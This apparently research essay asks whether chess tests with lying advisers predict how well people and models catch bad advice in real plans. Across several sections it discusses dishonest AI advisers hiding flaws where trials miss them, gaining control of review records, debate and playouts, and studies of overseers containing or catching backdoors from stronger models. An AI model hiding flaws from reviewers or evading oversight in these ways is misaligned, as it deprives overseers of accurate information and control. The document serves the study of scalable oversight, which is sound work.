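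In a game, a judge can check advice by looking for the opponent's most damaging reply. Many real plans have no opponent. A bridge can fail because of an unusual combination of wind and traffic that nobody was trying to produce, and a reviewer has no equally simple way to search for it. But a strong opponent will also exploit flaws that might never matter in a plan with no opponent. Results from chess may therefore overstate both how often people detect flaws and how much harm the undetected ones do.

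The kind of opponent also matters. A reader of Zane's second report noted that most chess programs don't set traps for people. Lying advisers therefore have to talk the player into a mistake, whereas with an opponent that does set traps, they could just keep quiet about one. The reader suggested using a program trained specifically to beat humans. Tasks with no opponent, such as Miller and colleagues' simulated bridge, would show how much judges depend on looking for the opponent's best reply.

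### Feedback and damage

A bad chess move often loses a piece within a few turns, and the judge can then stop trusting whoever recommended it. If a real plan takes years to fail, the reviewer may approve many more of the same adviser's plans before then. Tests that use whole games should therefore overstate how well people detect bad advice about slow plans. One commenter on the first LessWrong game preferred single positions partly for this reason, but also expected hindsight to be very useful in real research. For example, an AI system might predict which research direction a person will find promising after a day's thought, and the person could check that prediction the next day. Single positions would understate how much a reviewer can learn from results in work like this. An experimenter can cover both cases by telling some judges the result of each recommendation right away and telling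 others only at the end.

The damage from bad chess advice is also limited to the game. A player who loses can start again, and the adviser can influence the game only by sending messages. One forum commenter pointed out that Stockfish cannot change the rules or edit the position, whereas a more general system might win by cheating in ways its opponent did not expect. A step in a real plan can also weaken later reviews, for instance by giving the adviser control over the records that reviewers use. An ordinary chess test does not include this kind of harm, so its detection rate does not measure how often people would notice it.

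Experimenters can imitate parts of the open-world problem in games. They could end a whole series of games after the first loss, so that one mistake is final. They could also show the judge an engine's score every few moves and let the adviser recommend giving up those scores in exchange for a pawn. However, people who risk only a game or a few dollars may check advice less carefully than people who risk their company's data, so these experiments may understate how well people spot bad advice when the stakes are high.

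### Playing out a disagreement

If two advisers disagree about a move, they can play the position out against each other, and the judge needs only to see who wins. Irving and colleagues use Go as their example. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good, but two copies of AlphaZero can play on from that move to the end of the game, when even a novice can count the score.

Playing out a position to test advice works best when the advisers are equally strong, because a dishonest adviser who plays much better than the honest one could win from the worse position. Larger mistakes also take fewer games to expose. One playout is enough to show that capturing the queen in Légal's trap is a mistake, but a borderline blunder takes hundreds of games to show up.

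A commenter on Zane's proposal suggested having the advisers play many full games before every move, after which the player would copy the moves of whoever won most. A liar could win these games only by playing well, so the player would get good moves from both liars and honest advisers. To save time, the commenter proposed a betting market in which the advisers bet on how good a position is and settle the bets by playing it out. Liars who bet on false claims would gradually run out of money.

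Zane banned both methods because nobody can test a plan for controlling advanced AI by trying it in a distant galaxy and checking whether the galaxy survives. Zane would in principle have allowed a market among other inexperienced players, since real decision makers could also ask one another for forecasts. But somebody would probably have consulted a chess engine and made the market unrealistically accurate.

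The commenter replied that nobody could enforce such a ban, because an argument about chess easily turns into a game. One adviser says that a rook move loses to a knight capture, another replies that a queen move then wins, and the first points out a bishop move that stops the attack. The advisers have then in effect played out several moves. The commenter proposed letting each adviser send one recommendation and perhaps answer one question from the player, with no further discussion. Zane thought that real advisers would be able to argue back and forth to some extent, but that the world is too complex for their argument to amount to a trial run. Zane was willing to limit the exchanges or shorten the time.

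Neither limit works against short refutations. White's refutation in Légal's trap takes three plies after Black captures the queen, so an honest adviser can give all of it in one message. A test meant to exclude playouts needs positions in which the damage appears much later or depends on general judgement. *AI debate* relied on readers' cooperation, asking them not to use an engine and to avoid moving the pieces unless the readers were completely lost.

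A ban on specific lines can also make the test too hard. Such lines are among the best evidence an honest adviser has, and people who argue about real plans also describe what would happen next. A more informative test would use the same positions with no replies, one reply and unlimited replies, and report the detection rate for each.

How well can advisers play out a real plan in words? Irving and colleagues describe a method for checking claims about simulations in which each step follows exactly from the last. Suppose an adviser claims to know the state of a system after 1,000 steps. The adviser also states what the system's state will be after 500, and an opponent says which half contains an error. They split that half the same way and repeat. After about ten rounds, the dispute has narrowed to a single step, and the judge checks only that step.

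The method fails when the steps involve chance, because a dishonest adviser can predict a slightly lucky result for every step. Suppose the adviser predicts that each of a project's 30 tasks will finish half a standard deviation earlier than average. Any one task has about a 31 percent chance of finishing at least that early, so a judge who examined only one would find nothing wrong. But if the tasks vary independently, the chance that the whole project saves as much time as predicted is only about 0.3 percent.

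An honest adviser could expose this forecast by adding up the time it saves, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such a measure always exists. Without one, the honest adviser could present an equally plausible forecast that ends badly, but a dishonest adviser could use the same tactic to discredit a fair forecast. The researchers leave this problem open.

Zane's ban on playouts is therefore better suited to plans that can't be rehearsed, such as a country's new constitution. A company can rehearse a software change on a copy of its data, so for plans like that, a chess test without playouts takes away a tool the reviewer would have in practice.

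### Games with chance or hidden information

Another commenter asked why Zane had chosen a game without luck or hidden information. Poker or backgammon might make it easier for liars to fool the player and might also be more like real decisions. A bad result in backgammon may be due to the dice, so a liar can always blame bad luck. In poker, nobody can check a claim about an opponent's cards unless the opponent shows them.

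The protocol needs three clear levels of skill, which makes a game like backgammon harder to use. One forum member, who was not an expert at backgammon, could still win games against experts, and thought a beginner might also improve too quickly during the experiment. Zane agreed that such games could be somewhat more realistic, but expected to find fewer skilled players for less popular games.

According to estimates supplied by a reader, a player beats someone one standard deviation weaker 83 percent of the time in Go, 73 percent in chess and 54 percent in backgammon. At those rates, and ignoring draws, the stronger player would need a match of about seven games in chess to have a 90 percent chance of winning it, and over 300 in backgammon. In poker, skill prevails after about a hundred games, according to Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker*, a summary of research on skill in games.

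Wider skill gaps make this easier. According to *Skill v luck in determining backgammon winners* (2016), a master beats a beginner in about 75 percent of matches played to one point, but in nearly all matches played to 11 points or more.

Luck is a serious obstacle only if the experimenter judges advice by who wins. An engine can score each decision before the next dice roll. *Luck vs. skill in poker* (2014) discusses a similar way to separate luck from skill, using a player's equity, which is the size of the pot multiplied by the chance of winning it. Equity gained from the deal counts as luck and equity gained from the player's own betting as skill. If a new card raises the chance of winning a $100 pot from 40 to 70 percent, the player has gained $30 in equity by luck. An experimenter could score advisers and judges by their average error per decision, which would also separate the three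 skill levels without hundreds of games.

Hidden information used to be a harder problem because games that involve it lacked good engines. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, the first program to surpass the best humans at Fog of War chess, in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, a program for Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces and can arrange them in more than 10^33 ways. Ataraxos beat the most decorated Stratego player in history by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws.

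Fog of War chess would suit a test of advice. In Légal's trap, Black would see that the bishop can take White's queen, but would not see the white bishop on c4 or the knight on c3, the two pieces that make the capture a disaster in ordinary chess. An experimenter could let the adviser see the whole board, like an engineer who has inspected a site that the manager has never visited. The adviser could then lie about the facts as well as about what follows from them. Ordinary chess rules out such lies, so tests that use it probably overstate how well people and weaker AI systems can spot bad advice.

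Scoring would become more complicated. A recommendation might be sensible given what the judge could see and still lose to a hidden piece, so the experimenter would need one score based on the judge's view and another based on the full board. Strong players in these games also vary their moves to avoid becoming predictable, so there may be no single best move.

### When the reviewer can wait or refuse

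Most of these differences suggest that chess makes detecting bad advice look too easy, but chess may also understate what a reviewer can do. A chess player has to move before time runs out, even when every legal move makes the position worse. Someone reviewing a real plan can often refuse it, ask for a second opinion, or approve one part and see how it goes.

Suppose a plan has a 90 percent chance of being sound and gaining $10,000, and a 10 percent chance of hiding a flaw that costs $200,000. Approving it loses $11,000 on average, so the reviewer should refuse. Now suppose a small trial costs $1,000, reveals the flaw 80 percent of the time if there is one, and never makes a sound plan look flawed. Running the trial and approving the plan only if no flaw appears gains $4,000 on average. The reviewer can now use a plan that was too risky before, even though they are no better at reading plans.

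A dishonest adviser would try to hide the flaw where the trial won't reveal it. In this example, the trial is worth running only if it reveals more than 60 percent of flaws. Splitting a plan into stages has a similar weakness, because each stage may look harmless when the combination is harmful. The reviewer also may not see the later stages in advance. As one forum writer pointed out, a chess program can't list all its moves at the start of a game because there are too many possible replies, so it has to calculate again after each one. A long plan may likewise require people to go back to the adviser for instructions, and approving such a plan means trusting advice that doesn't exist yet.

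Rejecting proposals also has drawbacks. A company that rejects every one keeps its old problems, and a reviewer who faces a deadline or a competitor may not be able to wait.

Experimenters can add these options to chess. They could let the judge abandon a position for a fixed score, say 0.4 points, so that playing on is worthwhile only when the judge expects to score more. They could also let the judge take back one move per game after seeing the opponent's reply, as a substitute for a small trial. In Légal's trap, Black could take the queen, see White give check on f7, and reconsider. Comparing judges with and without this option would show how much of the harm from missed flaws a trial can prevent.

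### A software migration beside a chess line

An AI adviser might recommend moving a company's customer records to a new database. The company would copy the records over a weekend, switch to the new system on Monday and delete the old one after 30 days. The table compares claims the adviser might make with claims about taking the queen in Légal's trap.

| Claim about the migration | When the reviewer can check it | Similar claim in chess |
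|---|---|---|
| The new database can hold every field in the old records | In advance, by copying the records and comparing them | The bishop can legally take the queen |
| Copying will take six hours | In advance, approximately, by rehearsing it | White has no immediate checkmate after the capture |
| The system will cope with Monday's traffic | Partly in advance with simulated traffic, fully only during execution | White will take the bishop back |
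| The supplier will support the system for five years | Only during execution | Black will still be ahead ten moves later |
| Keeping the old system would have cost more | Never, because the company did not keep it | Taking the knight instead would have been worse |
| The adviser chose this supplier on merit | Never from the results alone | The adviser wants Black to win |

An engine can assess the first five chess claims before Black moves, and it can also score the alternative Black rejects. The company, however, will never find out exactly what keeping the old system would have cost. Neither the engine's assessments nor the company's results can show the adviser's motive.

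Suppose the plan has a hidden flaw because the program that prepares the company's annual accounts can read only the old database. The rehearsal and Monday both go well, and the company deletes the old system after 30 days. Eleven months later, the program can't prepare the accounts. A dishonest adviser would look for flaws like this one, which appear only when the plan can no longer be reversed.

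A reviewer who has never heard of the accounting program can still reduce the danger by keeping the old database for 13 months, so that the flaw would appear while the company could still return to the old system. The chess player who takes the queen cannot take the move back under the rules.

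## Whether detection in one task predicts detection in another

The most direct way to test whether results from chess carry over would be to give the same judges advice about chess moves and about real plans, then compare how much of the bad advice they catch in each. Nobody seems to have published such a study for chess or Go. The closest experiment is in *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026), which tested how the same six language models responded to advice in a puzzle game and in three realistic tasks.

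### The same models in a game and in realistic tasks

In web navigation, the model followed links between websites to find a safe download while avoiding sites with viruses. In online commerce, it chose among four listings and a scam for the same kind of item. In code merging, it chose one of four proposed changes to a program, only one of which fixed a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, advised it before every decision. The researchers gave GPT-5 the right choice and instructed it either to recommend that choice or to lead the judge away from it. The adviser therefore always had more information than the judge, whether or not it was better at the task.

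On average, the models solved about 71 percent of the tasks without advice, 91 percent with helpful advice and 31 percent with malicious advice. The table shows the effect of malicious advice in percentage points, and how many points two countermeasures recovered.

| Task | Effect of malicious advice | Won back by a warning | Won back by separate evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | −50.0 | +28.3 | +41.7 |
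| Online commerce | −46.1 | +25.0 | +45.0 |
| Code merging | −25.8 | +0.8 | +22.5 |

These are changes in success, which only roughly track detection, because a model can reject bad advice and still fail, or follow the advice on a task it would have failed anyway.

The game was Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Malicious advice lowered success there by 20 points on average, but two of the six models, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8, did no worse than without advice. Their results in the game did not predict their results in realistic tasks, where malicious advice lowered Qwen's success by 60 points in online commerce and Claude's by 75 points in web navigation, the largest drop in any realistic task. Claude also had the smallest drop, 10 points in code merging, so one realistic task was also a poor guide to another.

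There were only four web navigation tasks and ten of each other type, so the figures for individual models are rough. Also, if a model solves few puzzles on its own, bad advice cannot lower its score by much. Still, the comparison suggests that testing on one game is not enough to certify a judge.

Skill at a task did not reliably predict resistance to bad advice about it. Across the 18 combinations of model and realistic task, the correlation between success without advice and success under malicious advice was 0.28. With so few data points, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.2 and 0.66, so the result is consistent with either no link or a substantial one.

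The models could often tell that the advice was bad. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate each recommended action from −1 to 1 before acting, malicious recommendations averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. A judge that does well on a test asking for ratings may therefore do badly on one that records its actions. Max, the beginner in the second LessWrong game, similarly named both liars after losing the game by following advice from one of them.

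One countermeasure was a warning to the models that the advice might be manipulative. It helped in two tasks but made almost no difference in code merging, so a countermeasure that works in one task may fail in another. The other had the model state separately what the adviser recommended, how good that action was, and what the model would do without advice. A formula then selected the adviser's recommendation only if trust in the adviser exceeded the model's estimated success rate on its own.

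That rule is demanding because, if trust starts at one half and the model succeeds 71 percent of the time alone, the model takes the advice only if it rates the action above about 0.92. This follows from the researchers' formula, in which a single rating of v above zero raises trust to 0.5 + v²/4. Online commerce and code merging involve a single decision, so much of the protection there must come from ignoring advice, good or bad. Across all three tasks, the method lowered performance by 17 points when the advice was helpful.

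### A detector that learned from chess

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) tested transfer from chess more directly, though with a very simple judge. They trained a small neural network to use a weak language model's internal activity to recognise when the model had answered wrongly. They measured the network's performance by AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

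A detector trained on chess puzzles reached an AUC of 0.91 on new chess puzzles. One trained on a large set of general-knowledge questions averaged 0.92 on five other sets of multiple-choice questions. But a detector trained on chess reached only 0.56 on the multiple-choice questions. If suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, those AUCs correspond to d′ values of about 1.9, 2.0 and 0.2.

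The detector was excellent at chess and nearly useless outside it, and its chess results gave no indication of this. Moving from chess to general knowledge changed both the subject and the form of the answer, from a move to a choice among given options, so the experiment can't show which change caused the drop. A person who has learned to distrust smooth arguments might apply that distrust to new subjects, which a network that reads one model's activity cannot do.

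### How the effect of a skill gap depends on the task

A chess experiment might also aim to predict a trend, such as how quickly detection falls as the adviser grows stronger relative to the judge. Research on training strong models with weak supervisors gives some idea of how stable such trends are, because the researchers applied the same method to chess and to other tasks. These experiments involved no advice or attempts to deceive.

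Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a small language model label a set of examples, mistakes included, and trained a larger model on those labels. They compared this student with a copy trained on correct labels, whose performance they treated as the ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (trained student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

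If the supervisor gets 40 percent of answers right, the ceiling is 60 percent and the student gets 50 percent, the student has recovered (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or half of the gap, which is a PGR of 0.5. A PGR of zero means the student is no better than its supervisor.

On 22 language tasks, larger students recovered more of the gap. The largest often recovered over half, and the PGR was above 20 percent even with the weakest supervisors. In chess puzzles, the PGR fell as the student grew. It could exceed 40 percent when supervisor and student were close in size, but was near zero with the smallest supervisors. In a third task, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the PGR was usually about 10 percent.

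Training a series of models, each supervising a slightly larger one, helped in chess, but it helped little in the language tasks and not at all with chatbot answers. Someone who had studied only chess would have wrongly expected the language tasks to fail when the gap between supervisor and model was large, and to improve substantially when the steps were small. Part of the difference may come from the format, because the language tasks required a choice between two labels, while the chess puzzles required the move itself.

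The trend is not stable even within chess. Uzunoğlu and colleagues repeated this kind of training on chess puzzles with two newer families of models. They measured recovery from a base of zero because the untrained students solved no puzzles. The table instead applies the formula above to their results. "Random labels" means the student learned from a random selection of the teacher's answers, and "filtered labels" means it learned from the answers the error detector rated most reliable.

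| Teacher | Student | PGR, random labels | PGR, filtered labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-1B | 67% | 97% |
| OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-7B | 35% | 52% |
| OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-13B | 38% | 50% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-0.6B | 46% | 108% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | 94% | 115% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | 68% | 97% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | 89% | 103% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | 95% | 113% |

(The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. A PGR above 100 percent means that the student did better than a copy trained on correct labels for randomly chosen puzzles. The filter favoured easier puzzles, and about 95 percent of the answers it kept were right.)

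The larger OLMo2 students recovered less of the performance gap than the smallest one, as Burns and colleagues had found, but the Qwen3 students showed no such decline. A curve relating detection to skill gap may likewise hold only for the kind of judge that produced it, so an experimenter would need to test several kinds of judge before applying the curve to another task.

### One rating gap, four success rates

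Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often an overseer would succeed against an adversary rated 400 points higher. The estimated success rate was 13.5 percent in Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer, and 51.7 percent in Debate, where the overseer judges an argument between two models. It was 10.0 percent in Backdoor Code, where the overseer inspects programs for hidden behaviour, and 9.4 percent in Wargames, where the overseer tries to contain an AI system in a simulated story.

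The 400 points come from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two chatbots, and represent general ability rather than skill at any of these games. In each game, a model also has separate ratings as an overseer and as an adversary, which the researchers calculated from matches between models. Those two ratings determine who is likely to win, and each rises with general ability at its own rate.

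Suppose overseers and adversaries of equal general ability are also equally strong in some game, and consider an adversary whose general ability is 400 points above the overseer's. If the adversary's rating in the game rises point for point with its general ability, the overseer wins 9 percent of the time. If the rating rises only one point for every four, the gap in the game is 100 points and the overseer wins 36 percent of the time. The starting point also matters, since an overseer with a 200-point head start in the game would win 24 percent of the time in the first case.

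In Wargames, more capable adversaries won no more often than less capable ones, so the low estimate there must come from the overseer's weakness and from rules that favour the adversary. In Backdoor Code, more capable adversaries won more often, but mainly because more of their programs worked. Their working programs were no harder to catch than those of less capable adversaries. An overseer's success rate can therefore fall as the capability gap grows, even though detection stays the same.

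The 51.7 percent figure for Debate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. It is much higher than the figures for the other three games, but random players almost never win those. Within Debate, the judge's rating rose with general ability on three sets of questions and stayed mostly flat on a fourth.

All four figures are model-based estimates for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so two stages that each have a 32 percent chance of success give about a 10 percent chance overall. Engels and colleagues assumed that the stages are independent and chose the number of stages that gave the best result.

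An experimenter who compares chess with planning therefore has to measure the skill gap separately in each.

### When an argument between two AIs helps

A second adviser who argues against the first might help a weak judge in any task. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine sets of two-answer questions. Weak judges heard either two copies of a strong model arguing for opposite answers or a single adviser arguing for an answer that was wrong half the time. On all nine sets, the judges chose correctly more often after hearing both sides.

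Debate's advantage over an unaided judge depended on the type of task. It helped when the answer lay in a text that only the debaters could read, because they could quote the relevant passages. It helped little or not at all in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Chess resembles these latter tasks because the judge and advisers see the same board. Fog of War chess with an adviser who sees all the pieces would resemble the reading task. A test using ordinary chess might therefore understate the value of debate for plans that rest on facts the reviewer doesn't have.

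More recent work shows that debate can help even when nothing is hidden. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a strong model solve programming problems or logic puzzles and defend its solution. A second copy of that model then said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions.

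Adding the critic raised the score by 14.0 to 15.7 points in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, and made no clear difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, while their rate of rejecting right ones hardly changed. Both pairings tested on logic puzzles benefited, but only one of the three tested on programming did, so the type of task alone does not explain the result. (That one gained only 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions.)

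The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what it said. In the successful pairings, judges who had heard a critic checked the solution themselves in at least 91 percent of their correct verdicts. One of the other judges did so in 82 percent without a critic but only 31 percent with one, having begun to summarise the critic's argument instead of testing it.

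*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the same experiments, describes a success and a failure. One programming problem asked for a tree with a given number of nodes whose branch sizes add up to a given total. The judge accepted a faulty solution after trying the examples supplied with the problem. The critic pointed out that the program missed an impossible case: a tree with three nodes can't have a total of 3, because the minimum is 5. The judge worked through the case and changed its verdict.

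In the failure, the critic correctly said that another program gave the wrong output for an input of zero. The judge incorrectly wrote in a table of checks that the program handled zero as a special case, and dismissed the objection with high confidence. Max likewise dismissed his honest adviser's last warning without checking it.

A single criticism was enough to get the benefit. When the researchers removed all later replies, the judges in the successful pairings reached the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time. If chess is similar, a critic who gives one short refutation may help as much as a long discussion, provided the judge plays out the moves. Whether this works for plans depends on how often a critic can reduce a flaw to something that easy to check. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues could not separate the critic's advantage from the models' general ability, and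 they say they don't know whether the result extends to research plans or long projects.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

A judge can seem to oversee a stronger adviser without checking any of its advice. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reanalyses the conversations and suggests that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

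On questions of factual knowledge, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. If cross-examining the model had caused the improvement, one might expect the opposite. The evidence is indirect, because harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern did not appear in questions about long stories that people had no time to read in full, where they would rarely have known the answer themselves.

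A calculation shows why this habit looks like oversight. Suppose each question has four possible answers, people guess when they don't know, and the model's errors are unrelated to what people know.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the person knows | 40% | 5% |
| Model's accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Person's accuracy alone | 55% | 29% |
| Accuracy of person and model together | 76% | 90.5% |
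| Model's errors that the person corrects | 40% | 5% |

At the small gap, the person and the model together do much better than either alone, although the person hasn't examined any arguments. At the large gap, their combined accuracy is even higher, but the person corrects almost none of the model's errors. An experiment that reported only combined accuracy would therefore make oversight appear to improve as the gap grew, even though it had almost disappeared. The person would never catch a liar who lied only on questions whose answers the person didn't know.

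Recchia and colleagues also ran an experiment on questions that few participants could answer themselves. They gave 106 people 48 two-choice questions each about surgery, two areas of law, and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75 percent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to investigate.

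The two groups were right 73 and 74 percent of the time, so hours of research did no better than copying GPT-4. When the model was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after their research, though less so than when it was right. Several wrote that they had found nothing to contradict it. The suggestions didn't help. Experts later judged that only 39 percent of those given for wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right one.

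The chess players in Lebanon kept their own answers in about half of their disagreements with a master, whereas these participants largely went along with the model. The people, the advisers and the tasks all differed, so we cannot say which difference mattered. But if people resist advice about chess and defer to advice about surgery, a chess test would overstate how often they reject bad surgical advice, even if they were equally poor at recognising bad advice in both subjects.

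The answer-or-defer habit can be tested in chess. Judges who have it should reject bad advice in positions where they already know a good move and accept nearly all advice elsewhere. Their detection rate should fall towards zero as the adviser's mistakes move into harder positions, even if an honest adviser still helps them win more games.

An experimenter could check this by having players of the same strength choose moves without advice, then selecting the positions that almost all of them get wrong. If judges either choose their own move or defer to the advice, they will reject good and bad advice equally often in those positions, so their d′ will be close to zero. If they still reject bad advice more often than good, checking the advice is helping them tell the two apart. Judges as stubborn as the players in Lebanon might also have a d′ near zero, but they would reject far more of the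 advice.

### A direct test of transfer

A direct test would give each judge advice about chess and about a practical plan that the experimenter can score. The plan could be a software migration on a copy of a company's data, with a flaw planted in advance. The experimenter would carry out every plan, including those the judge rejected, and check whether the records arrive intact and the company's other programs still work. This test can't cover plans that nobody can rehearse.

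The experimenter can't use ratings to match the skill gaps, because no rating scale covers both tasks, but could instead measure how often the adviser's proposal turns out better than the judge's own. A chess adviser rated 400 points above the judge would score about 91 percent against them, so the adviser's migration plan should also beat the judge's in about 91 percent of cases. The flaws should be equally hard to notice in both tasks. If 70 percent of players without advice would make the bad move, about 70 percent of people who write their own migration plan should make the planted mistake. The experimenter needs to test at least two sizes of skill gap to see whether detection falls at the same rate in both tasks.

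Everything else should stay as similar as possible, because a difference between the tasks might otherwise come from the format, as it may have for the error detector trained on chess. In both tasks, judges would accept or reject one recommendation at a time, each given with a reason of similar length. The share of bad advice, the warning and the payment would also be the same. Half the judges would start with chess and half with the plans.

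The experimenter would publish a prediction before the judges it covers see any plans. One way is to test half of the judges on both tasks, fit a formula relating d′ in chess to d′ for plans, and apply it unchanged to the other half's chess results to predict how they will do on plans. The prediction should cover both the average level and the order of the judges, because chess results might show who is better at spotting bad plans without showing how many they will miss. Readiness to reject advice needs a separate prediction, since a judge who is quick to reject advice in chess may also be quick to reject plans.

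A judge's own skill at planning migrations may be easier to measure than their chess results. The chess test is useful only if it better predicts whether the judge will detect bad migration advice.

Such a study would need more judges than the six models that Robinson and colleagues tested, but the number is feasible. Suppose each judge sees 40 good and 40 bad recommendations in each task, and judges' true d′ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.4. Measurement error would then reduce a true correlation of 0.6 between the tasks to an observed correlation of about 0.4, and the study would need around 50 judges for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Copies of one language model would not count as separate judges, so most of the judges would have to be people or a wide range of models.

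If detection in chess does not predict detection in real planning, adding a third task, such as Sokoban, would help explain why. If detection in chess did not predict detection in the third task either, the problem would be transfer between any two tasks, and making the chess test more like real planning might not fix it.
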